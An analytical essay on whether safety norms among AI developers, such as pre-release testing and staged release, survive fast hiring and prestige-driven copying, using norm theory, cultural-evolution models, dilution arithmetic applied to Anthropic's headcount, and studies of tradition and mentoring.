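# Will safety norms among AI developers survive generational turnover and prestige competition?

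## What safety norms in AI development are, and how a norm passes between people

A safety norm in AI development is a shared expectation, among the people who build AI systems, that developers follow some cautious practice and ought to follow it, whether or not a written rule requires it. Such practices include testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Most of them took shape in the late 2010s and early 2020s among perhaps a few hundred people at a handful of organisations, many of whom knew each other. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now employ many thousands of people. Most of these employees arrived later and took no part in the discussions that produced the practices, and they compete with colleagues and rival companies for money and standing. Whether the practices last depends a good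 deal on how norms pass from one person to the next, which scholars were studying long before large language models existed.

### The two expectations behind a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others follow it (the empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it too (the normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may reward or punish them. The preference for complying is conditional, so people would rather not comply if either expectation were missing.

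The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the formal definition. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to conform to it provided that both expectations hold. Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers. Only those who believe that the expectations do hold will act on the norm. So a norm can exist in a group where hardly anyone follows it, and people can stop following it without changing their values. For example, an engineer might gladly delay a release for another month of testing if she thought other teams did the same. If she stops believing that they do, she is still a conditional follower, but she won't act on the norm. People also differ in how many others they think must conform before they will do so themselves.

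Bicchieri reserves the term for situations in which self-interest pulls against the rule. Safety testing is one of those, since it costs time that a rival may not spend. Her illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, and it carries over easily. Suppose that two developers each decide whether to spend an extra month on testing or to skip it, with her payoffs:

| Outcome for one developer | Payoff | Rank if purely self-interested | Rank if following the norm |
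|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Both skip | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| It skips, the other tests | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| It tests, the other skips | 0 | 4th | 4th |

A self-interested developer skips the month of testing whatever the other does, because skipping earns it 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips. A developer that follows the norm does better by matching what the other does. If both follow the norm, it is stable for both to test or for both to skip, and which happens depends on what each expects of the other. Reassuring developers that others are testing can therefore matter as much as persuading them of the danger.

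A norm differs from a private belief. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A person's disapproval of bribes is weak evidence of whether he will pay one, and a poll showing that AI researchers worry about catastrophe would likewise be weak evidence of a norm. A norm also differs from a habit, such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect anyone else to.

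People enforce written rules through formal penalties, but they enforce norms, if at all, through gossip, open censure or ostracism. This distinction needs care with frontier developers because they have put so much in writing. Many have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The document can stay on the website unchanged after the staff have stopped expecting anyone to act on it.

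### The practices and where they came from

Six practices recur in discussions of how frontier developers ought to behave:

- Testing for dangerous abilities before release: developers check whether a model could, for instance, help someone to make a weapon or break into computer systems before outsiders can use it.
- Publishing test results: they report what the tests found, including results that reflect badly on the product.
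- Staged release: they put a system out in steps, a weaker version or a smaller audience first, and watch what people do with it before taking the next step.
- Admitting outside evaluators: they give independent testers or government bodies enough access to check the company's own findings.
- Halting at a stated danger level: they name in advance a level of risk at which they will stop, and stop if they cannot bring the risk down.
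- Letting staff raise concerns: they allow employees to challenge a safety decision without losing their jobs or pay over it.

Staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. At the time, researchers usually shared their models openly and expected others to do the same. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some seeing a bid for media attention. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released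 larger versions in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Other groups took up the practice within months, though no rule obliged them to. In August, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted a similar approach. More than five groups had rebuilt GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, noting that this matched the size of the models others had made public. That looks a lot like the effect of an empirical expectation. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a stake in showing that its experiment had caught on. The restraint was also brief. By November other developers had released larger models, though OpenAI kept to its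 schedule to give later developers a complete test case.

Five years later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies put many of these expectations in writing as voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. Each company promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to publish a safety framework, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are softer on outside evaluators, whose results companies should consider "as appropriate", and on publication, where companies may withhold commercially sensitive details. They do not cover staged release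 or the freedom of staff to raise concerns. Signatories may also change their approach if they give public reasons, and several have since revised their frameworks.

In Bicchieri's terms, the Seoul commitments put on record a normative expectation between companies, though not between the people who work in them. They could do less to establish the empirical expectation that others comply, because much of the testing happens out of other firms' sight and people have to infer compliance from whatever they can see. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct may outlast other norms because nobody notices the defectors, but may then decay very quickly once the scale of defection becomes public. Published test results, besides informing customers, are one of the few ways for one developer to learn that another still tests.

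### How a norm becomes more or less common

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs and practices become more or less common as people learn them from one another. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) built much of its mathematical framework by adapting methods from population biology. Researchers start from what individuals do when they learn and work out what follows for the whole population. Intuition alone is a poor guide to this step, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). In practice, researchers count the share of people who hold a belief or follow a practice and ask what could change that share.

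*Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) lists the possible causes of cultural change. For a norm inside a company or an industry, the causes other than chance amount to changes in who belongs to the group, whom its members copy, and what counts as following the norm.

The share of a group that holds a norm can fall without anyone changing their mind. This happens when newcomers hold the norm less often than existing members do, or when the most cautious people leave first. People who move can also bring a norm to a new organization. For example, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people credited on the first GPT-2 announcement, later left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic.

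Developers can copy a practice from one another without anyone changing jobs, as Hugging Face did when it adopted staged release. They can just as easily copy the habit of skipping a test.

The content of a norm can change even if the number of people who profess it does not. Suppose a team inherits the rule that a new model gets a month of testing, cuts this to a week under a deadline, and teaches the next recruits that careful people test for a week. Everyone on the team still professes to test before release, so a survey asking staff whether they believe in pre-release testing would miss the change. Mesoudi lists this kind of change as guided variation or transformation, in which learners alter what they have learned in a consistent direction before they pass it on. His table shows no genetic counterpart for it. OECS notes that researchers have long disputed how much of cultural change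 comes from such reshaping and how much from selective copying.

### Whom people copy

People tend to copy some people and behaviors more than others. Researchers call these tendencies transmission biases, using "bias" in its statistical sense. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) illustrates several of them with the ways table-tennis players grip the paddle, and the same example can illustrate the ones that matter most among AI developers.

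Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the majority's practice more often than its share of the group would predict. If 60% of the players use one grip and 80% of beginners take it up, the beginners are conformist. If they had copied players at random, only 60% would have taken it up, and the grip would have become no more common.

Payoff bias is the tendency to copy whoever appears to do best. A beginner might watch a match and copy the winner's grip without knowing whether it contributed to the win.

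Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people who get respect and attention from others. For example, a beginner might see a crowd around one player and copy that player's grip without looking at the score.

Payoff and prestige are easy to run together, because crowds often do gather around the best players. Egozi and Ram, who use the name success bias for what is here payoff bias, pull them apart in a model in which newcomers choose their role models one after another. The chance that the next newcomer picks role model *j* is proportional to

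*αβⱼ* + (1 − *α*)*Kⱼ*

where *βⱼ* measures how successful *j* appears, *Kⱼ* is the number of newcomers who have already picked *j*, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that success carries against prestige. When *α* is close to 1, the practices of successful people spread steadily, as natural selection spreads a useful gene. When *α* is close to 0, every role model starts with practically the same chance, and whoever happens to attract the first few copiers goes on to attract more. Prestige alone favours no practice on average. It speeds change up and makes the result hang on early accidents.

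If that carries over to AI developers, prestige can either strengthen or weaken caution, depending largely on who drew attention early and what they drew it for. The payoff half of the model fits AI developers less well, because Egozi and Ram make success depend on the practice that people copy, whereas a laboratory may succeed for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests.

### Generations, and the limits of the models

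In the same model, a new population completely replaces the old one at every step, which doesn't happen in companies. The nearest thing to a generation in an AI company is a hiring cohort, the people who join in one period and learn the job from those already there. At a fast-growing developer, that period may be a year or less, so a norm may have to pass through five or six cohorts in as many years. Cohorts overlap, which helps because veterans stay on to teach. But recruits also learn from each other, presumably more so when many join at once, and in cultural-evolution models, learning from peers changes a culture faster than learning from parents does.

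The main weakness of this approach is that researchers built its models for populations other than AI developers. Mesoudi's survey covers languages, prehistoric toolkits and cattle-keeping societies, and he points out that modellers simplify on purpose, for instance by assuming infinitely large populations. *Cultural Evolution Theory and Organizations* argues for extending the theory to firms, but much of its argument is a programme for future research. *Formalising prestige bias* observes that there is less theoretical work on prestige bias than on other biases, even for human groups in general. No study has measured all of these processes (hiring, departures, copying, shifting standards) together inside an AI company. The models are therefore a better guide to the direction of a process's effect than to its size in any actual firm.

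Companies also have managers, and a rule about whom beginners copy does not capture a chief executive's power to quickly introduce or abolish a practice by order. The models also mostly track a trait that a person either has or lacks, while a norm in Bicchieri's sense consists of what people expect of one another. A recruit can copy the testing procedure on her first day but take far longer to learn whether her colleagues would mind if she skipped it.

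## How fast new hires outnumber those who set the norm

Dilution is the fall in the share of staff who hold a norm when new hires are less likely to hold it than existing staff. Estimating its size takes only simple arithmetic, the company's headcount, and a guess about how many recruits hold the norm.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a company has *N* employees, of whom a share *p* hold the norm. Over the next year it grows at a rate *g*, so *g* = 0.5 means it ends the year with 50% more staff. A share *d* of the original staff leave in that time. Assume for now that those who leave are, on average, as cautious as those who stay.

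1. Of the original employees, (1 − *d*)*N* remain, and (1 − *d*)*pN* of those hold the norm.
2. The company ends the year with (1 + *g*)*N* employees. It has to replace its leavers as well as grow, so it needs (1 + *g*)*N* − (1 − *d*)*N* = (*g* + *d*)*N* recruits.
3. If a share *h* of the recruits hold the norm, they add (*g* + *d*)*hN* holders.
4. Adding the two groups of holders and dividing by the new headcount gives the new share, *p′*:

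*p′* = [(1 − *d*)*p* + (*g* + *d*)*h*] / (1 + *g*)

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 900 of whom hold the norm. In a year it loses 10% of its staff and hires 1,100 people, doubling in size, and half of the recruits hold the norm. Of the 900 people who stay, 810 hold it, as do 550 of the recruits. That makes 1,360 out of 2,000, or 68%, down from 90% a year earlier.

Subtracting *h* from both sides shows where the share is heading:

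*p′* − *h* = *k*(*p* − *h*), where *k* = (1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*)

Here *k* is the fraction of year-end staff who were already there at the start of the year. Each year, the gap between the company's share and the recruits' share, *h*, shrinks to *k* times its former size. In the example, *k* is 0.45, so a gap of 40 percentage points becomes one of 18. The company's share therefore moves towards *h* wherever it started. Faster growth and more departures both lower *k*, which speeds up this change.

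The table shows how much the pace matters. The last column assumes that 90% of initial staff and 50% of recruits hold the norm.

| Yearly growth | Yearly departures | *k* | Time for half the gap to close | Share holding the norm after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 | 6.6 years | 79% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.75 | 2.4 years | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.45 | 10 months | 54% |
| 169% | 10% | 0.33 | 8 months | 52% |

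The attitudes of a company's early staff last for years after recruiters change whom they hire if the company has stopped growing, but are mostly gone by the end of the second year if it doubles in size every year. Fast growth can also improve norms, since a careless company that doubles in size by hiring people from more careful places becomes more careful just as quickly.

### Anthropic since the end of 2024

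The growth rate in the table's last row is Anthropic's. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The count is unusually reliable for a frontier developer because it comes from the registration filing for Anthropic's share sale. The workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, equivalent to steady growth of 169% a year, or doubling about every eight and a half months.

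Even if nobody left in that time, at most 940 of the 5,300, or 18%, were there before 2025. There are at least 4.6 newcomers for every veteran. How many people in either group hold a given safety norm is unknown, so any figure for the whole company rests on assumptions. Suppose that 90% of the old staff hold it and half of the new staff do. Then 57% of the whole company holds it (0.18 × 90% + 0.82 × 50%). Keeping the old staff at 90% and changing only the assumption about new hires gives very different results:

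| Assumed share of new hires holding the norm (*h*) | Resulting share of all staff |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 24% |

The assumption about veterans matters much less. If half of the new hires hold the norm, raising the share among veterans from 60% to 100% lifts the company's total from 52% to 59%. Raising the share among new hires from 60% to 100%, with veterans at 90%, lifts it from 65% to 98%. Random departures matter even less at this rate of growth. If a tenth of the veterans had left each year, the total in the 57% case would be 56%. (Departures are a different matter if the most cautious people are the ones who go, which a later section takes up.)

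The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. The estimate fits the company's headcount. If a company grows steadily and loses nobody, half its staff have joined since it was half its present size, which for Anthropic was eight and a half months ago. But Kedrosky based his estimate on the company's youth and rapid growth, so it is hardly independent evidence. He also argues that a staff of mostly newcomers could strain a firm that claims to serve a mission, and that early and late joiners may differ in what they stand to gain from their shares.

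There is some reason to think *p* started high. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and policy specialists who work on the dangers of advanced AI. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The five accounts are what one would expect if dilution were under way, but they could also have other explanations. The company was becoming far more commercial in the same period. Fast hiring can also disrupt careful work even when every recruit is as careful as the veterans, because people who have just met coordinate badly. An outsider who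 hears that a team skipped a test can't easily tell which of these was the cause.

Headcount is also a crude measure. It includes salespeople and contract staff as well as the people who train and test models, and the two groups may have grown at different rates. The formula weights all employees equally, although a few senior people decide whether a model is ready for release. If most of them are veterans, the norm could be safer than it appears from the company-wide figure of 57%, at least until they leave or delegate those decisions.

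Not all the newcomers are beginners. Anthropic's workforce has reportedly been getting older (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, found that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Whether this favors caution depends on where the recruits come from. An experienced engineer brings habits from a previous employer, and those may be stricter or laxer than Anthropic's. For a company that hires this way, *h* depends heavily on the norms of the firms and universities around it.

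### What the pool of recruits thinks about risk

Surveys of AI researchers are the closest available evidence on *h*, but they sample the pool that developers hire from rather than the people developers choose.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 different authors on 43,325 AI-related papers posted to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. Some were researchers from other sciences who apply AI tools, or social scientists who study them. Even so, the early safety community could fill only a small share of the jobs at companies that each hire thousands.

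The team invited 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, to take part in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the people invited. Only 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. The researchers also asked an open question about the one thing that most worried people about AI, and sorted the answers into categories:

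| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The early staff of a company like Anthropic may have joined because they feared a catastrophe, but few people in the wider hiring pool have that as their main concern. For this belief, *h* is probably far below *p* at any developer that started in the safety community and now recruits broadly.

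Newcomers may still support safety tests. A researcher who worries most about malicious use has good reason to check whether a model helps people make weapons. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Support for testing may therefore be much more common among recruits than fear of extinction. The practices most likely to weaken are presumably those that make sense only to someone who takes a catastrophe seriously, such as halting development at a stated danger level while the product is selling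 well.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, asked 2,778 researchers, recruited through their contributions to major conferences and journals, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That is a reasonable objection, but their own open question can also hide views, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might still write "misinformation" when allowed a single worry. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, with a response rate of about 8%, which found that 41% were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. A question about the single greatest worry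 can't show that combination.

Frontier developers' recruits are unlikely to be typical of the pool, and one difference that probably matters is whether they expect AGI. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't), but they were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. A company that selects for belief in AGI may therefore get recruits who are both more alert to the danger and more impatient with delay, and it isn't obvious which would affect their work more.

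O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' worries by gender, sector and several attitudes, but not by age or seniority, so their survey doesn't show whether younger researchers hold different views from older ones. The most relevant comparison is by sector. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more worried about hype (7% against 4%) and about jobs (9% against 7%). However, 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, and the answers date from before most of Anthropic's hiring. People who were academics in the summer of 2024 may well be among the new staff of 2026, and their views may have changed since.

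### When a culture survives growth

The dilution formula assumes that each person's attitude is fixed on the day they join. This is its strongest and least realistic assumption, because people learn from their colleagues. The organisational researchers Harrison and Carroll dropped it. Their model of organisational culture combines hiring, socialization (members absorbing the culture on the job) and turnover. They used it in computer simulations of organisations going through growth, decline, mergers and failure.

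Counting who joins, who leaves and who influences whom is appealing partly because it leaves less room for storytelling. Carroll complained in a Stanford GSB article (2006) that people can justify any merger by talking about culture, saying that one will work because the two firms are so alike and another because their differences complement each other. An observer of AI companies can likewise tell a plausible story about a strong mission that survives growth or about one that growth destroys.

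Harrison and Carroll found that hiring, departures and growth are central to shaping a culture, which supports the basic concern about dilution. But constant turnover need not wear a culture away, because colleagues keep influencing one another after they are hired. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison simulated an organisation in which every member influences every other. Each member's enculturation, or how far they have absorbed the culture, shifts in response to colleagues. The strength of the tie between two members also changes, depending on how culturally similar they are.

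A small addition to the dilution formula shows how much difference this kind of learning can make. Let *s* be the share of people without the norm who take it up from colleagues in the course of a year, and suppose that nobody who holds it gives it up. The share at the end of the year is then *p′* + *s*(1 − *p′*). Repeating the calculation year after year, with half of all recruits holding the norm on arrival and 10% of staff leaving each year, takes the company to these long-run levels:

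| Share who learn the norm each year (*s*) | Company that does not grow | Company growing by 169% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 86% | 64% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

These values of *s* are illustrations, since nobody knows the true value. Fast growth still lowers the share of staff who hold the norm, because a fast-growing company always contains many people who haven't yet had time to learn it. But if there is any learning, the share settles above *h* and stays there as long as the company keeps growing at the same rate. At *s* = 50%, four fifths of the staff hold the norm in a company that nearly triples every year, even though only half of its new hires arrive holding it. So whether rapid growth ruins a norm depends on how *s* compares with the rate of hiring.

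The calculation favours the fast-growing company by holding *s* constant however many newcomers there are, as if a veteran could influence five recruits as thoroughly as one. If that influence weakens as the number of recruits rises, *s* falls when the company most needs it to be high. Recruits in a large intake will probably also take many of their cues from one another. If only half of them hold the norm, those cues pull towards *h* and away from the veterans' standard.

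The simulations also differ in who can influence whom. *Opinion transmission in organizations* models when a shared opinion can outlast the people who first held it, in a network where colleagues seek advice from one another. The model applies to matters on which staff have some discretion, as they often do over how thoroughly to test. It builds on an earlier approach in which people influence each other only if their views already overlap enough. Under that assumption, a company could win over recruits who are mildly sceptical of a safety practice, but not those who think it pointless. A low *h* would then do more lasting damage if the recruits who lack the norm reject it outright than if they have never come across it.

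Learning from colleagues also takes those colleagues' time, which is already scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. A veteran who spends the day checking agents' work has less time to show a new colleague why the team runs a test that nobody has failed yet.

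## How newcomers are taught a norm, and who has reason to teach them

The more recruits learn from their colleagues, the better a norm withstands fast hiring. But recruits soon teach later recruits, and they can't pass on what they didn't learn. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied this problem by giving a small group a task and replacing its members one at a time until none of the original members is left. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews these experiments and suggests that they can simulate a business with frequent staff turnover.

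### What survives when the founders have gone

The best-known experiment of this kind is Jacobs and Campbell's *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961). It used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. Participants estimated aloud how far the light had moved, after hearing the experimenters' confederates give greatly exaggerated estimates. Most gave high estimates too. After each round, the experimenters replaced one member of the group with someone new, starting with the confederates. The exaggeration lasted for about four or five replacements after the last confederate left. Estimates then drifted back to those of groups that had never included a confederate.

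Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Each newcomer partly believed the group and partly their own eyes, and passed on the compromise. Such losses compound. If each cohort of recruits at a company follows a practice 90% as strictly as the cohort that taught it, the fifth cohort to learn it will follow it 59% as strictly as the founders did. At 80% per cohort, the figure is 33%.

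The planted norm faded because each newcomer's own experience contradicted it. That norm was false, and safety norms presumably are not, but a sound norm can fade for the same reason. An engineer who has run the same test on twenty models and found nothing has a personal reason to think the test unnecessary, even if it is still worth running on the next model.

How difficult a norm is to follow also affects whether it lasts. Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture*, taught some starting groups an easy strategy for a task and others a more complicated one. Groups passed on the easy strategy faithfully over several generations but soon abandoned the complicated one. A safety test that runs automatically whenever someone trains a model should therefore outlast one that takes three teams and a week of meetings, even if people value both equally.

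A norm may also last because people benefit from following it. Baum, Richerson and colleagues tested this in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, with 278 students who chose between a quick reward and larger earnings over time. Groups of four solved anagrams printed on red or blue cards. A red card paid each member 10 cents. A blue card paid each member 25 cents, but the group then had to sit idle for one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes the experimenter replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. The approximate earnings below are based on the average time to solve an anagram, about a minute.

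| Pause after a blue card | Earnings per generation, all red | Earnings per generation, all blue | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weak preference for blue overall, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | General preference for red, but two groups later swung towards blue |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | All strongly preferred red by the fourth generation |

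With the longer pauses, choosing blue is a little like releasing a model early, because the reward is immediate and the loss comes later. Groups learned to resist blue, and taught newcomers to do the same, when the loss was large and came within minutes. When blue cost them only about a sixth of their earnings, the tradition was less secure. Skipping a safety test usually has no visible consequence, and the harm the test might have prevented may be years away or never come. A team is therefore unlikely to learn the value of testing from its own results and has to rely on what its veterans say.

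Baum and colleagues also counted how often members gave newcomers accurate information about the task, inaccurate information (which they labelled "mythology") and instructions to choose one colour without a reason. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, existing members steered newcomers towards the better choice with both true and false information about the payoffs. A practice can evidently survive without its correct explanation. But a team that has forgotten why it runs a test will struggle to tell when a new kind of model has made the test useless.

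It also matters whether people receive advice or only a record of what others did. *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2003) describes an experiment in which pairs of players played a game for a fixed number of rounds before successors replaced them. The two players separately chose one of two options. They earned money only if their choices matched, but one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. Some successors could see what every earlier pair had chosen and earned. Others got advice from the previous generation on what to choose and why. As Mesoudi and Whiten describe the results, advice produced conventions that stayed stable for long periods, with brief bursts of change between them, while history without advice produced continual fluctuation.

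A company's archive of past release decisions is a history in this sense. A recruit can learn from it that the company delayed a model by six weeks in 2024, but perhaps not whether her colleagues regard the delay as an example to follow or a mistake, so someone has to explain that to her. In Bicchieri's terms, the archive supports an expectation about what people do, and advice adds one about what they think others ought to do.

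Advice doesn't always spread cooperation, though. *Trust and trustworthiness in games* (2025) describes an experiment in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. It reports that advice from earlier players made senders send less, while receivers tended to return more. Advisers apparently taught their successors to behave well but expect less of others. Veterans at a frontier developer might likewise teach recruits to test carefully but assume that rivals won't, which would undermine the companies' shared expectation of careful testing.

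Newcomers also learn a norm more faithfully when they think of themselves as joining an organisation. In 1977, Zucker repeated the point-of-light experiment with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten report that participants then passed on the arbitrary norm significantly more faithfully. This may help companies with a strong sense of mission pass on safety norms, but it would help them pass on bad habits just as well.

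The experiments used groups of strangers who spent minutes together and had little at stake. The results are most useful for showing which kinds of norm fade sooner than others. They cannot be used to estimate how many years at a company would correspond to four or five replacements of group members in a dark room.

### The mark that training leaves

Evidence from medicine suggests that what people learn early in their careers can affect their work long afterwards. *Evaluating Obstetrical Residency Programs Using Patient Outcomes* (Asch, Nicholson and colleagues, 2009) examined about 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who performed them had trained in 107 residency programmes, the hospital posts in which American doctors learn a speciality. The study ranked the programmes by how often their former trainees' patients suffered major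 complications, adjusting for differences between patients. The rate was 13.6% for doctors from the worst fifth of programmes, about a third higher than the 10.3% for doctors from the best fifth.

Good programmes may simply attract good doctors rather than produce them. Asch and colleagues adjusted for medical licensing exam scores, and the ranking barely changed. Academic ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the doctors may still have differed in diligence or temperament, which the exams don't measure. Complication rates also don't separate skill from norms. A doctor may have fewer complications because she learned a better technique or learned to call for help sooner.

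If the finding carries over to AI, a researcher's first employer could affect how she works for years after she leaves. The dilution formula takes the share of recruits who hold a norm as given, but that share depends on who trained them. A developer's training would also affect its competitors, because staff who move to them bring the caution or corner-cutting they learned.

Spending time with a mentor doesn't guarantee good conduct, however. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007) tested this in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have to do with scientists' misbehavior?* They used a 2002 survey of American scientists with funding from the National Institutes of Health, to which 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers gave usable answers. Respondents reported their own conduct in eight categories of problematic behaviour, such as mishandling data.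 Among the early-career researchers, the associations with different kinds of teaching pointed in opposite directions:

| Kind of teaching | Association with problematic behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mentoring on research | Lower odds |
| Mentoring on ethics | Lower odds |
| Personal mentoring | Lower odds |
| Mentoring on financial issues | Higher odds |
| Mentoring on professional survival | Higher odds |
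| Formal training in research ethics | More problems with data |

A mentor who explains how to win grants and keep a job is also teaching a norm, perhaps that results come first. But these findings are correlations based on self-reports, and about half of those invited did not answer the survey. Researchers in highly competitive fields may both seek more advice on survival and misbehave more, without the advice causing the misconduct. Ethics training may also make people better at recognising their own lapses, and so more likely to report them. The pattern was different among mid-career researchers. For them, one form of ethics training was associated with lower odds of problems in three categories (policy, the use of funds and cutting corners), while mentoring on ethics was associated with lower odds only for policy. It would therefore be rash to conclude that ethics courses make scientists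 worse, or that only a mentor can teach good conduct.

A frontier developer that assigns every recruit a mentor could strengthen caution or weaken it, depending on what the mentors teach. One mentor might show a newcomer how to investigate an odd test result, while another might show her which results the leadership likes to see before a launch.

### Who gains from teaching

Good mentoring takes a senior person's time, and the benefit goes largely to others. One series of experiments on advice between generations dealt with this problem by letting players earn half of whatever their successors won, on top of their own winnings, which gave them a reason to advise well. Few employers have such a rule, but the economists Alan Morrison and William Wilhelm argue that partnership once gave investment banks something close to it.

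Their argument, which they set out in *Partnership Firms, Reputation, and Human Capital* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

1. Clients pay an investment bank for judgment and discretion, which juniors can learn only by working alongside seniors.
2. No contract can compel a senior banker to teach well, because a court couldn't tell whether he had done so.
3. A partner's wealth is tied up in the firm. He gets it out by selling his stake to the next generation of partners when he retires.
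4. The next generation will pay a good price only if the firm still has its reputation, which depends on whether its juniors have learned the work.
5. A partner who neglects his juniors therefore damages the value of what he will later sell.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters who buys a partner's stake. Suppose teaching juniors takes up partner time worth *c*, the stake loses *L* in value if they go untaught, and the buyer has a chance *q* of noticing. The partner gains by teaching if *qL* is greater than *c*. With invented figures, let *c* be $1 million and *L* be $6 million. Juniors who buy the stake know whether anyone taught them, so *q* might be 0.9, and neglect would cost the partner $5.4 million on average. An investor on the stock market can hardly see inside the firm. If *q* falls to 0.1, the expected cost of neglect is only $600,000, and the partner does better to spend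 his time on clients.

The history of the banks broadly fits. The New York Stock Exchange barred its member firms from going public until 1970. The large investment banks then went public in waves, including Merrill Lynch in 1971, Morgan Stanley in 1986 and Goldman Sachs in 1999. In *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (2008), Morrison and Wilhelm attribute the timing to technology. Early computers made size more valuable in retail brokerage, where banks handled many small orders, and the banks that did most of this business went public first. Banks that relied on advising large clients remained partnerships longer, until cheaper computers and financial engineering let people learn more of their skills from a textbook or build them into software.

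But this evidence mostly covers which banks floated and when, not how much time seniors spent with juniors before and after. The flotations also have simpler explanations. Trading and underwriting came to need more capital than partners could supply, and partners had an interest in cashing out at a high price. Even Morrison and Wilhelm argue that banks gave up partnership partly because apprenticeship had already become less valuable. On their account, some of the decline in mentoring came before the flotations, so the flotations can't be blamed for everything that followed.

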